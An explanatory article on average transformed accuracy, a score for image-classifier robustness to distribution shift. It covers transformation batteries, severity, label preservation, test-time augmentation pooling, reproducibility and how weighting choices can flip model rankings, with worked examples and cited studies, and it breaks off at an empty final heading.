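# Averaging classifier accuracy over random test-time transformations as a measure of robustness to distribution shift

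## What the score is, and what it is meant to measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of dog breeds or blood cell types. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. To measure how well one works, an evaluator runs it on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. The share it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy, called "clean" because the images are unaltered.

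Average transformed accuracy is a second score computed from the same model and test set. The evaluator applies a list of changes to the test images, such as blurring them, shifting their colours, mirroring them, or tilting them as if the camera had stood to one side. The score is the model's mean accuracy across these changes. The transformation battery is the list together with the range of strengths for each change, and the strength of a change is its severity. A model with 90% clean accuracy might average 80% over a mild battery and 60% over a harsh one, so the score means little without a description of the battery.

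The score is meant to measure robustness to distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Such a shift can happen when a hospital replaces its scanner or phone owners start using a new filter. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified test images, is a poor guide to this robustness because the test images usually come from the same collection effort as the training images. High clean accuracy mainly shows that the model can handle more images like the ones it was trained on.

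### Making a shift on purpose

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset shift as training on samples from one joint distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$, and testing on a different one, $P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is an image and $Y$ is its correct class. In the special case of covariate shift, $P_{\text{train}}(X)$ and $P_{\text{test}}(X)$ differ, but the relation of image to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where the animals look different but keep the same labels.

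It takes work to collect and label cartoons, but almost none to transform images that already have labels, provided the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct class unchanged. *DC4L* (2023) defines this formally using a hypothetical oracle classifier $C^*$ that always returns the true class. A transformation $T$ is label-preserving if $C^*(T(x)) = C^*(x)$ for every image $x$. Applying such a $T$ to a whole test set creates an artificial covariate shift, in which the pixels follow a distribution that was rare or absent in training but every old label still holds. Ten thousand test images and twenty transformations yield 200,000 labelled test cases, and the only work left is running the model on them.

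*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses this recipe to simulate covariate drift in its test streams, applying blur, noise or colour jitter to the images and keeping the labels. To simulate "concept drift", it keeps the images and permutes the labels, which changes the meaning of the classes. Average transformed accuracy concerns only covariate drift, so a model that scores well on it could still fail completely under concept drift.

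Few real transformations satisfy the definition for every image. Mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) warns about flips and rotations wherever orientation carries meaning, and about shears and translations strong enough to push key features out of the frame. Severity can also break the condition. If photographs of leopards and jaguars are blurred enough, the image no longer determines which animal it shows, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed too. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* accordingly claims only that the relation stays "approximately stable", which is about as much as anyone can promise for a typical battery.

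### Why many changes, and why average them

An evaluator who knows which shift to expect doesn't need a proxy. They can, for example, photograph objects in fog, label the pictures and measure accuracy on them. They can't do this for shifts nobody has thought of, and there is no complete list of possible shifts. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measurement over every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, because "every possible corruption" has no formal description.

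Content moderation shows how open-ended the list of transformations can be. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) considers software that screens social-network uploads for violence or adult content, where users may filter, recolour and otherwise edit a picture in any combination. Papakipos and Bitton (2022) presented *AugLy*, a Meta AI software library that imitates such edits, including emoji overlays and fake screenshots. They tested it on 250 images from the validation set of ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph collection on which most of this research relies, and measured how far the accuracy of three well-known classifiers fell under each edit. They chose strengths at which the edit was very noticeable but a person could still recognise the content. They reported a separate result for each edit, whereas average transformed accuracy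 combines results across edits into a single number.

The argument for that step is based on sampling. If a model stays accurate under many changes that have little in common, it will probably also be more accurate under a change that nobody tested. On this view, no single transformation has to be realistic. Solarisation, which inverts the bright tones of an image, rarely happens to a real photograph by accident, but it belongs in the test set of transformations as an example of the strange things that can happen to pixels.

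This inference is fairly loose, because a battery of transformations is not a random sample of the shifts that occur in the world. People pick transformations largely because image libraries make them easy to apply, and those libraries offer many colour changes but few new camera angles or unfamiliar backgrounds. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* also cites evidence from a large testbed that classifiers robust to synthetic changes are not necessarily robust to natural shifts, which arise from how people collected or made the images.

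### Expected accuracy over a distribution of corruptions

The usual formal statement comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed set of synthetically degraded ImageNet pictures. They start from a classifier $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of image-label pairs, so that clean accuracy is

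$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big).$$

They then add a set $C$ of corruption functions, such as noise, blur or fog, with a probability for each that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy when corruptions arrive with those probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

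To compute corruption robustness, we apply each corruption to all the images, measure the classifier's accuracy, and take the weighted mean over corruptions. This equals the probability that the classifier is right on a random image with a random corruption, if each corruption is drawn with probability equal to its weight. Corruption robustness is therefore ordinary accuracy on a test distribution that mixes all the corrupted versions of the images. This fits the wider practice that Djolonga and colleagues describe, in which the typical robustness score is expected accuracy under the shifted distribution.

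Average transformed accuracy is the same idea with a broader set of functions. With $K$ transformations $T_1,\dots,T_K$ and $N$ test images, the evaluator estimates it as

$$A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_k(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the weights to follow real-world frequency, but this estimate counts every transformation equally. Nobody has frequencies for solarisation or perspective tilts, and researchers rarely try to supply them even for ordinary corruptions. For example, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) repeats the expectation formula and then reports a plain average over 19 corruptions at five severities. The score still has the form of an expected accuracy, but it would only be the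 accuracy to expect if all the transformations in the battery occurred equally often, which they don't in any real setting.

*Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (2024), for example, tests a six-class model that recognises AI-generated pictures. Its accuracy is 90.90% on unaltered images, 86.66% after random changes of brightness and contrast, 90.60% after a gamma change (a non-linear brightening or darkening), 90.19% after JPEG compression, 81.56% under one kind of blur and 54.73% under Gaussian blur. The reported average of 82.44% includes the unaltered images as one of six conditions. The mean over the five alterations alone is 80.75%. Gaussian blur causes most of the drop in both averages.

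Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast their average-case measure with adversarial robustness, where an attacker who knows the classifier searches for the most damaging small change to an image. For a battery of transformations, the corresponding measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed transformation. Worst-case accuracy can be very low even when average accuracy is high.

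### Three quantities that share a name

Researchers call adding transformed copies of images to a training set "data augmentation", so they call transforming images at test time "test-time augmentation". The name is unfortunate because people use the transformed copies in at least three ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

Average transformed accuracy is the mean of the classifier's accuracy over the transformed copies. Test-time augmentation, by contrast, usually means pooling a model's outputs on several versions of one image into a single prediction, as in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020). The outputs are pooled by voting or by averaging the class probabilities, in the hope that the combined prediction will be better than any single one. The transformations are then part of the system being tested, so the accuracy of the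 pooled prediction is the accuracy of the model, transformations and pooling together.

Prediction consistency, the third quantity, is how often the model gives a transformed image the class it gave the original. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a version for small perturbations $\varepsilon$ by replacing the true label in their formula with the model's own output, so that $f(c(x)) = y$ becomes $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$. Measuring it requires no labels, but a model can be consistently wrong. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, computed the share of six mild changes that left each prediction unchanged, and found that models for a retinal-scan task made many errors that none of the six changes altered.

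A single image can show how these measures differ. Suppose the picture shows a dog and the evaluator makes five transformed copies. The model labels three of them "dog", one "wolf" and one "fox". The image contributes 3/5 = 0.6 to average transformed accuracy. Under pooling, it counts as fully correct because the majority vote is "dog". Its consistency is 0.6 if the model labels the original image "dog", but 0.2 if it labels the original "wolf". The image adds nothing to worst-case accuracy because the model mislabels two of the copies. The table compares this case with two others.

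| Outputs on five copies of a dog picture | Contribution to average | Most common class | Consistency if the original output was "dog" | Consistency if it was "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dog, dog, wolf, fox | 0.6 | dog (right) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| dog, dog, wolf, fox, cat | 0.4 | dog (right) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| dog, dog, wolf, wolf, wolf | 0.4 | wolf (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The second and third rows have the same average but opposite pooled results, because errors change the outcome of the vote only when enough of them agree on the same wrong label. A test set of only first-row images would have an average transformed accuracy of 60% and a pooled accuracy of 100%.

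For two-class problems there is an exact relation. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) compares a model's ordinary prediction with the average of its outputs on the original image and one transformed copy, and splits the change in error into an accuracy part and a diversity part. Let $a$ be clean accuracy, $t$ accuracy on the transformed copies and $s$ prediction consistency. In those terms the split becomes

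$$\text{change in error}=\frac{a-t}{2}-\frac{1-s}{4}.$$

If $a = 0.90$ and $t = 0.84$, pooling lowers the error by 0.02 when consistency is 0.80 but raises it by 0.01 when consistency is 0.92. Transformed accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether pooling helps. The error here is a scaled squared error, which counts a disagreement between the two outputs as only a quarter of a mistake, so the formula favors pooling. If a coin toss broke ties, pooled accuracy would be the midpoint of $a$ and $t$.

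Pooling usually improves accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it also introduces some errors. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam and colleagues made 30 versions of each test image, using two flips, five crops and three zoom levels, and averaged each of four standard networks' outputs over these versions. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, rose from 75.78% to 76.91%, according to the paper's results table. Accuracy also rose for the smaller ResNet-18, but a little over a third of the labels that pooling changed ended up incorrect. Many of the new errors came from the crops, which favour small or off-centre objects. For example, a picture labelled "palace" was classified as "dome" after pooling.

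Pooling can also lower accuracy. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) found that pooling 50 views did so in 11 of 12 pairings of model and medical dataset. The models were small networks trained from scratch on 28-by-28-pixel images, where even a slight rotation disturbs much of the picture, so the result may not carry over to larger photographs. The experiment also included runs with a single random view per image, and accuracy in such a run is an estimate of average transformed accuracy. For ResNet-18 on tissue slides, accuracy was 87.0% on clean images, fell by as much as 43 points to around 44% with one random view, and reached only 55.4% with 50 pooled views.

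## The transformations and their strength

Most batteries use the same dozen or so edits from standard image libraries such as torchvision, which accompanies PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. These libraries represent an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue channels. In the formulas below, $x$ is one of these numbers, on a scale from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum), though image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255.

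Geometric transformations move pixels around, photometric transformations change their colours in place, and smoothing mixes each pixel with its neighbours.

### Moving pixels: flips, rotation and perspective

A horizontal flip of an image $W$ pixels wide moves the pixel in column $j$ to column $W-1-j$, counting from 0. A vertical flip does the same with rows. Neither has a strength setting. Both preserve all the information in the image, since repeating the flip restores the original.

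Rotation has one parameter, the angle $\theta$. To fill the output pixel at position $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, the software looks up the input at $(u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta,\; -u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta)$. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software blends the nearest ones, which blurs the picture slightly. Rotation also moves the corners out of the frame and leaves empty triangles, often filled with black. A rotation test therefore measures the effects of the blur and the empty corners as well as the angle.

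A perspective warp imitates a camera standing to one side. It looks up each output pixel at

$$u'=\frac{au+bv+c}{gu+hv+1},\qquad v'=\frac{du+ev+f}{gu+hv+1}.$$

The new positions of the four corners determine the eight coefficients. When $g$ and $h$ are zero, parallel lines stay parallel; otherwise they can converge. In PyTorch's *RandomPerspective*, the "distortion scale" controls the strength and is 0.5 by default. It fills empty areas with 0 (black) by default.

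Geometric transformations remove cues about an object's position, orientation and outline but mostly preserve its colours and textures. At high severity, they also move parts of the object out of the frame.

### Changing colours in place

Colour jitter randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The table gives the rules for these four changes and for three cruder colour edits, following PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*. "Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and those above 1 become 1. The grey value of a pixel is $g = 0.2989R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, and $m$ is the mean grey value of the whole image.

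| Transformation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, factor $b$ | clip$(bx)$ | $b=2$: 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.7 becomes 1 |
| Contrast, factor $c$ | clip$(cx+(1-c)m)$ | $c=0.5$, $m=0.4$: 0.8 becomes 0.6 |
| Saturation, factor $s$ | clip$(sx+(1-s)g)$ | $s=0$: the pixel turns grey |
| Hue, shift $\delta$ | position on the colour wheel moves by $\delta$ of a full turn | $\delta=1/3$: red becomes green |
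| Solarisation, threshold $t$ | $1-x$ if $x\ge t$, otherwise $x$ | $t=0.5$: 0.8 becomes 0.2, and 0.3 stays |
| Posterisation, $k$ bits | keep the $k$ leading binary digits of $x$ | $k=4$: 200 (out of 255) becomes 192 |
| Inversion | $1-x$ | 0.8 becomes 0.2 |

These edits remove information about absolute colour and leave most edges and shapes where they were. How much information they destroy has little to do with how strange the result looks. Inversion turns a photograph into a negative, but a second inversion restores it exactly. Doubling the brightness looks far more natural, but it turns every value above 0.5 into full white, and no later step can recover the differences. Solarisation at a threshold of 0.5 inverts the tones above 0.5, so 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.2. Posterisation to four bits leaves 16 levels per channel instead of 256, which turns a smooth sky into bands.

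Transformations with the same name can also follow different rules. Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, has one saturation function that scales saturation on the colour wheel and another that blends the image with its grey version. For a dull red pixel with channels (0.80, 0.40, 0.40), a factor of 1.5 gives (0.80, 0.20, 0.20) with the first function and about (0.94, 0.34, 0.34) with the second. A description such as "saturation 1.5" is therefore incomplete without the library and function.

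### Smoothing

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour $u$ columns and $v$ rows away gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$, in pixels, sets the strength. A second parameter, the kernel size, sets how far out the average reaches. By default, PyTorch's *GaussianBlur* draws $\sigma$ at random between 0.1 and 2.0. At $\sigma=2$, the pixel next door counts 88% as much as the central one. At $\sigma=0.1$, its weight is so close to zero that the picture doesn't change.

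Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail such as fur, lettering and thin lines but keeps the layout and the broad areas of colour. Many batteries also include random noise, which fits none of the three groups. Noise obscures fine detail by adding a different random amount to every pixel.

### Random settings, combinations and order

An evaluator can fix the severity or draw a new one at random for each image. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color*, a brightness jitter of 0.5 means a factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Half of those draws fall between 0.75 and 1.25, so the typical image changes much less than the range allows.

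Many of these functions also have a probability of application, because programmers wrote them for training, where it helps to leave some images alone. The default for solarisation, posterisation and inversion is 0.5. This is a trap for anyone who reuses the functions to score a model. If a transformation applies with probability $p$, the measured accuracy is

$$p\,t+(1-p)\,a,$$

where $t$ is accuracy on transformed images and $a$ is clean accuracy. A model with 90% clean accuracy that falls to 50% under solarisation would appear to score 70% at the default setting. For an evaluation, $p$ should normally be 1.

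Evaluators can apply transformations one at a time or chain several on the same image. Single transformations show which change the model can't handle. Chains are more like real image editing, but they make failures harder to explain, and several moderate changes can add up to a severe one. The order of the transformations also affects the result. Doubling the brightness of a pixel with value 0.8 raises it to 1, the maximum, and halving it then gives 0.5, but halving first gives 0.4 and doubling then restores 0.8. Torchvision's colour jitter shuffles its four adjustments for every draw, so the same image can come out differently on two draws with identical factors.

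Before a network receives a picture, software normally resizes it to a standard size and then normalises it by subtracting an average value from each channel and dividing by a standard deviation. A blur's strength depends on whether it is applied before or after resizing, because its width $\sigma$ is measured in pixels. If a photograph 1,024 pixels wide is blurred with $\sigma=2$ and then reduced to 256 pixels, the blur shrinks to about $\sigma=0.5$. Applying the same $\sigma=2$ blur after resizing makes it four times as strong.

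Colour edits belong before normalisation. Normalised values are negative wherever the picture is darker than average, and the brightness rule would clip them to 0, erasing the darker part of the picture. PyTorch warns that hue jitter doesn't work on negative values, but its brightness function doesn't check for them, so applying it after normalisation could go unnoticed and make the model look fragile.

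### Severity can decide the result

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) tested four networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using horizontal and vertical flips and many strengths of rotation, shifting, zooming, noise and rectangular cut-outs. Two were ResNets, which recognize an image by combining small local patterns, and two were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. All four designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the sizes of the accuracy drops are of historical interest. The table shows accuracy in percent for one network of each type.

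| Change to the images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| Rotation by 5° | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Rotation by 10° | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Rotation by 45° | 60.9 | 59.9 |
| Rotation by 90° | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| Noise, standard deviation up to 0.05 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Noise, standard deviation up to 0.5 | 12.9 | 32.4 |
| Shrinking to 0.8 of the size | 74.2 | 73.8 |
| Shrinking to 0.2 of the size | 4.7 | 7.1 |
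| Horizontal flip | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| Vertical flip | 51.6 | 46.9 |

ResNet-50 lost 1.6 points of accuracy at 10 degrees of rotation and 15.3 at 45. An evaluator could truthfully call the network robust to rotation or not, depending on the angle tested. The ranking of the two networks also depends on the angle. The transformer leads by 0.4 points at 5 degrees, the two are nearly level at 10, and ResNet-50 leads by 3.2 at 90.

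Strength has just as large an effect on an average. With only two transformations, rotation and noise, at mild settings of 10 degrees and 0.05, ResNet-50 averages 73.9% and the transformer 74.9%. At 45 degrees and 0.5, the same models average 36.9% and 46.1%. The gap grows from one point to nine, and nearly all of the nine-point gap comes from noise.

Drawing severities at random reduces such differences. If accuracy changes linearly between Maheshwari's measurements for clockwise rotation, an angle drawn uniformly between 0 and 45 degrees would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6.4 points on average, less than half the loss at 45 degrees. An angle drawn between 0 and 10 degrees would lower it by about 0.7 points, so two papers that both list "random rotation" could report losses that differ by a factor of nine.

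Maheshwari instead used the same numbers to question small leads on ImageNet. Researchers often publish a new method because it beats the old ones by a point or two, and tilting the test images slightly can lower accuracy by as much. The worry is reasonable, although a tilt that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged.

### When the label changes

A drop in accuracy is evidence of poor robustness only if the transformation preserves the label, which depends on the classes as much as on the transformation. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped upside down, so nearly all of the 24.6 points that ResNet-50 lost under vertical flips reflect real errors. Tissue under a microscope has no correct orientation, so any rotation preserves its label.

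Flips can change an image's correct label, most obviously when the image shows writing. A mirrored "b" is a "d", and a "b" flipped top to bottom is a "p". On a seven-segment display, such as a digital clock, a mirrored 2 is exactly a 5. A mirrored "turn left" road sign means "turn right". In all these cases, a model that classifies the transformed image correctly is marked wrong, so a more accurate model would get a lower score. *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (Cohen and Giryes, 2021) uses horizontal flips on every dataset except SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

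Whether a transformation preserves an image's class can depend on its strength. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but at around 90 degrees people would probably disagree, and at 180 degrees it becomes a 9. The same applies to hue when colour defines the class. A shift of a third of the colour wheel turns a red traffic light green, and much smaller shifts could make ripe fruit look unripe. One of torchvision's preset colour distortions limits hue shifts to 0.05 of the wheel, or 18 degrees, which is safe for most objects but perhaps not for two bird species that differ by a shade of yellow.

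Strong blur or shrinking can make leopards and jaguars indistinguishable, and can even remove the object altogether. A tennis ball six pixels wide disappears into the grass under a blur of similar width, leaving the image labeled with an object nobody could see. A model can still classify such an image correctly by guessing from the surrounding tennis court, so the score partly measures knowledge of typical backgrounds.

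Cohen and Giryes chose the strengths of their transformations by altering images until a person struggled to recognise them. Their defence against adversarial attacks uses a second classifier that takes the network's outputs on many randomised copies of each image, so this rule suited their aim of producing varied copies. The same rule is risky for scoring robustness because labels start to become unreliable at the strongest settings. However, they drew the blur and noise strengths at random from almost nothing up to the limit, so many copies would have been milder.

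A more direct check is to show people a sample of the transformed images without the originals and ask them for the label. If they get 80% right, a model that scores 78% has little room to improve, and the evaluator should lower the severity or drop the transformation. This requires some of the labelling effort the method was supposed to save, but a few hundred images per transformation would identify the worst cases.

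### How one study chose twelve transformations

Few papers explain why they chose their transformations. One exception is *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues pooled the outputs on transformed copies of each input to make those sets smaller. They were not scoring robustness, but anyone designing a robustness test of this kind also has to choose transformations.

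They began with the transformations in AutoAugment, a method that searches for good training augmentations, and removed two kinds. Cutout, which blanks a rectangle of the image, went because it clearly fails to preserve labels in many domains. Others went because they duplicated something already on the list. Brightness, contrast, saturation and colour overlap with colour jitter, while equalisation and solarisation overlap with autocontrast and inversion. (Autocontrast stretches the tones so that the darkest becomes black and the brightest white.) These were the twelve that remained:

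| Group | Transformations and settings |
|---|---|
| Geometric | shear up to 10° either way; rotation up to 10° either way; vertical shift up to 10% of the height; small random crop; horizontal flip |
| Photometric | autocontrast; inversion; posterisation to 4 bits; colour jitter with brightness, contrast and saturation factors from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Smoothing and sharpening | blur with kernel size 5; sharpness factor 1.3; sharpness factor 0.7 |

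Removing duplicates made sense for Shanmugam and colleagues because they learned a weight for each transformation and wanted to interpret the weights. Duplicates harm a plain average differently, because five versions of a colour change count five times. Solarisation and inversion overlap only partly, though. They are identical at a threshold of 0, but at a middle threshold solarisation merges bright and dark tones, which inversion never does.

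The transformations also vary widely in severity. A colour factor between 0.9 and 1.1 is hard to see, while inversion drastically changes nearly every pixel and would ruin any class defined by colour. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the twelve transformations don't always preserve labels, and they relied on the learned weights to discount the bad ones. Blur, reduced sharpness and shear consistently received a weight of zero. An average over a set of transformations doesn't discount the bad ones unless the evaluator adds a way to do so.

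The blur setting shows why parameters need checking. The paper gives $\sigma$ as 0.1 to 0.2 and describes this as the default. At 0.2, a neighbouring pixel has about four millionths of the central pixel's weight, so the blurred image would be a copy of the original. Torchvision's default runs up to 2.0, so the figure may be a misprint. If the figure is correct, one of the twelve transformations did nothing, which would explain its weight of zero.

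### A graded battery for prostate tissue

A fuller example comes from medical imaging and includes a check against real changes of laboratory and scanner. The Python package StrongAugment can produce a shifted copy of a dataset by applying the same edit at the same strength to every image. The usage example in PyPI's *strong augment* sets gamma to 0.2, which raises each pixel value to the power 0.2, so a dark tone of 0.1 becomes a fairly light 0.63.

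The package's developers used such copies in 2022 to test networks that separate cancerous from benign prostate tissue. They trained on 4.7 million image tiles from Helsinki University Hospital and tested on 5,655 tiles from a Dutch medical centre. Their shifts included hue, brightness, solarisation, noise, embossing and JPEG compression, each at increasing magnitudes. A second set varied the intensity of haematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes that colour tissue slides purple and pink. A general image library would not include that transformation, but dye intensity is one of the main differences between pathology laboratories.

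The developers trained five networks with each of four augmentation methods. StrongAugment chains many strong edits on each image. RandAugment and TrivialAugment are general-purpose methods, and RandAugment-HE is a version of RandAugment adapted to stained tissue. The developers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a network ranks a random cancerous tile above a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. They plotted a separate curve for each transformation instead of computing one average.

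On the unaltered Dutch tiles, all four groups performed about equally well, but small shifts separated them. Networks trained with RandAugment or TrivialAugment fell to chance level under modest changes of dye, while the StrongAugment networks held steady. When brightness was doubled, StrongAugment's AUROC was 0.461 higher than TrivialAugment's, almost the full difference between perfect and random classification. TrivialAugment had used an even wider range of brightness in training, so training on a transformation did not guarantee robustness to it. The StrongAugment networks were also robust to noise, embossing and JPEG compression, none of which were used in their training.

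The developers then tested the networks on tissue from other sites. Those trained with RandAugment or RandAugment-HE matched those trained with StrongAugment on datasets from Helsinki, Stockholm and the Netherlands, so these datasets alone would not have revealed a problem. But on a dataset from Vancouver, the AUROC of the RandAugment and RandAugment-HE networks fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Tests on the shifted copies had already revealed this weakness without any images from Vancouver.

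For the last test, the developers took tissue from three prostate specimens and varied the laboratory (four), the type of glass slide (three) and the scanner (two), giving 72 cases. StrongAugment beat RandAugment by at least 0.03 AUROC in 24 cases, TrivialAugment in 28 and RandAugment-HE in 10, and it did worse by that margin in only one. The ranking from the synthetic shifts therefore broadly held under real ones. The test is small, since the tissue came from three patients, one person labelled the slides and there were only four training recipes to rank. It also favours a battery chosen by people who knew the field, because they would expect the variation in colour and staining that a change of laboratory produces.

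## From single predictions to one number

To compute average transformed accuracy, an evaluator needs $n$ labelled test images, a battery of $K$ transformations and a trained model that stays fixed throughout. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix a random seed for every pair of image and transformation, so that anyone can reproduce each random angle, colour factor or noise pattern.
2. Apply transformation $k$ to image $i$.
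3. Run the model on the result and take the class it ranks highest.
4. Record $z_{ik}=1$ if that class matches the image's original label and $z_{ik}=0$ if it doesn't.
5. Average over the images to get the accuracy $t_k$ under each transformation.
6. Average those accuracies over the transformations to get the score $S$.

The general formula lets the transformations have unequal weights:

$$t_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_{ik},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,t_k,$$

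where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. With every weight equal to $1/K$, $S$ is the plain average.

It is useful to keep the whole table of results, with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The column means show which transformations reduce the model's accuracy, and the standard error can be calculated from the row means.

If the battery applies a transformation at several severities, the evaluator should average over those first, so that the transformation doesn't count several times.

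In step 1, computing each seed from the image's number and the transformation's number keeps a photograph's angle the same when the batch size changes. A single seed at the start of the run isn't enough, because software usually draws random numbers in the order in which it loads the images.

### Every model needs the same images

Averaging over thousands of images mostly evens out the luck of the random draws, but it does not remove the effect of differences in how two laboratories prepare their images. Those differences can change accuracy by much more than the gap between models.

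The clearest case comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with one trained on noisy images, using the corruptions of ImageNet-C. They ran the test twice, first adding the corruptions in memory and then using the published files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as lightly compressed JPEGs. These were the accuracies under Gaussian noise, averaged over five severities:

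| | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Network trained on noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Barely visible compression cut the noise-trained network's lead over the ordinary network from 27.2 points to 3.7. At the strongest noise setting, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. If one laboratory had tested the ordinary network on the uncompressed images in memory and another had tested the noise-trained network on the compressed files, both would have reported 40.3%, and a reader would have concluded that training on noise has no benefit. The comparison is fair with either version of the images, as long as both networks are tested on the same one.

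Smaller differences arise before any transformation is applied. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that accuracy drops when a deployed model's JPEG decoder differs from the one used in training. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) built a benchmark from such differences, using three common decoders and six resizing methods. It stored the processed images as arrays of numbers instead of JPEGs so that others could reproduce the results.

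The same precaution applies to a transformation battery. The evaluator transforms the images once, saves them without lossy compression and runs every model on the saved copies. Ten thousand images of 224 by 224 pixels under five transformations take up about 7.5 gigabytes as raw arrays. If the models expect different input sizes, the evaluator should save the copies before the final resizing.

### Two models, five transformations

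Take two invented models, A and B, with these accuracies in percent:

| | Clean | Flip | Blur | Colour jitter | Perspective | Solarisation | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 92 | 70 | 88 | 80 | 50 | 76 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 80 | 86 | 74 | 55 | 77 |

B wins by a point, although A is more accurate on clean images and under three of the five transformations. Without solarisation the models tie at 82.5, and without solarisation or blur A wins by 86.7 to 83.3. An evaluator could justify leaving out both, because solarised photographs are rare and the cameras in question may focus well, and would then report the opposite result from the same predictions.

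Leaving out a transformation reduces its weight to zero, but smaller changes in weight can also reverse the ranking. Blur has a weight of 20% in the plain average. If the evaluator lowers it and splits the rest equally among the other four transformations, A overtakes B once blur's weight falls below one-ninth, or about 11%. Grouping the transformations into families can instead favour B. If geometric changes (flip and perspective), colour changes (jitter and solarisation) and smoothing (blur) each count for a third, B leads by 77.5 to 75, because blur is alone in its family and gets the full third.

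Equal weights are also a choice, and their main advantage is that nobody can tune them to favour a model. Unequal weights make sense when the evaluator knows roughly how often each change occurs in use, or how serious an error would be, and settles the weights before seeing any results. When neither is known, it helps to show how the ranking depends on the weights. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) did this in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* for an image benchmark of many tasks, and found that a model with a poor overall rank can be the best when certain tasks count for more.

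Published benchmarks show the same sensitivity. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examined 55 language models on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and found that the choice of tasks could drastically change the models' ranking. But models that did badly on every task rarely made the top five under any selection, so a battery is more reliable for separating good models from bad ones than for picking the best of several good ones.

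Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three quick checks on a lead in an average score. They need only the accuracies in the table, and B's lead fails all of them:

- The mean difference should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across tests. B's lead is 1 point and the standard deviation is 6.4, a ratio of 0.16.
- The leader should win more than 60% of the tests. B wins two of five.
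- It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tests to erase the lead. Removing blur alone, one test in five, puts A ahead by 77.5 to 76.25.

Oh applied these checks to leading models on ten public benchmarks and found that more than half of the comparisons failed at least one. The cut-offs are conventions, and with only five transformations the third check is coarse. B still has the higher average, but calling it "more robust" suggests much more than that.

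### How much the choice of images matters

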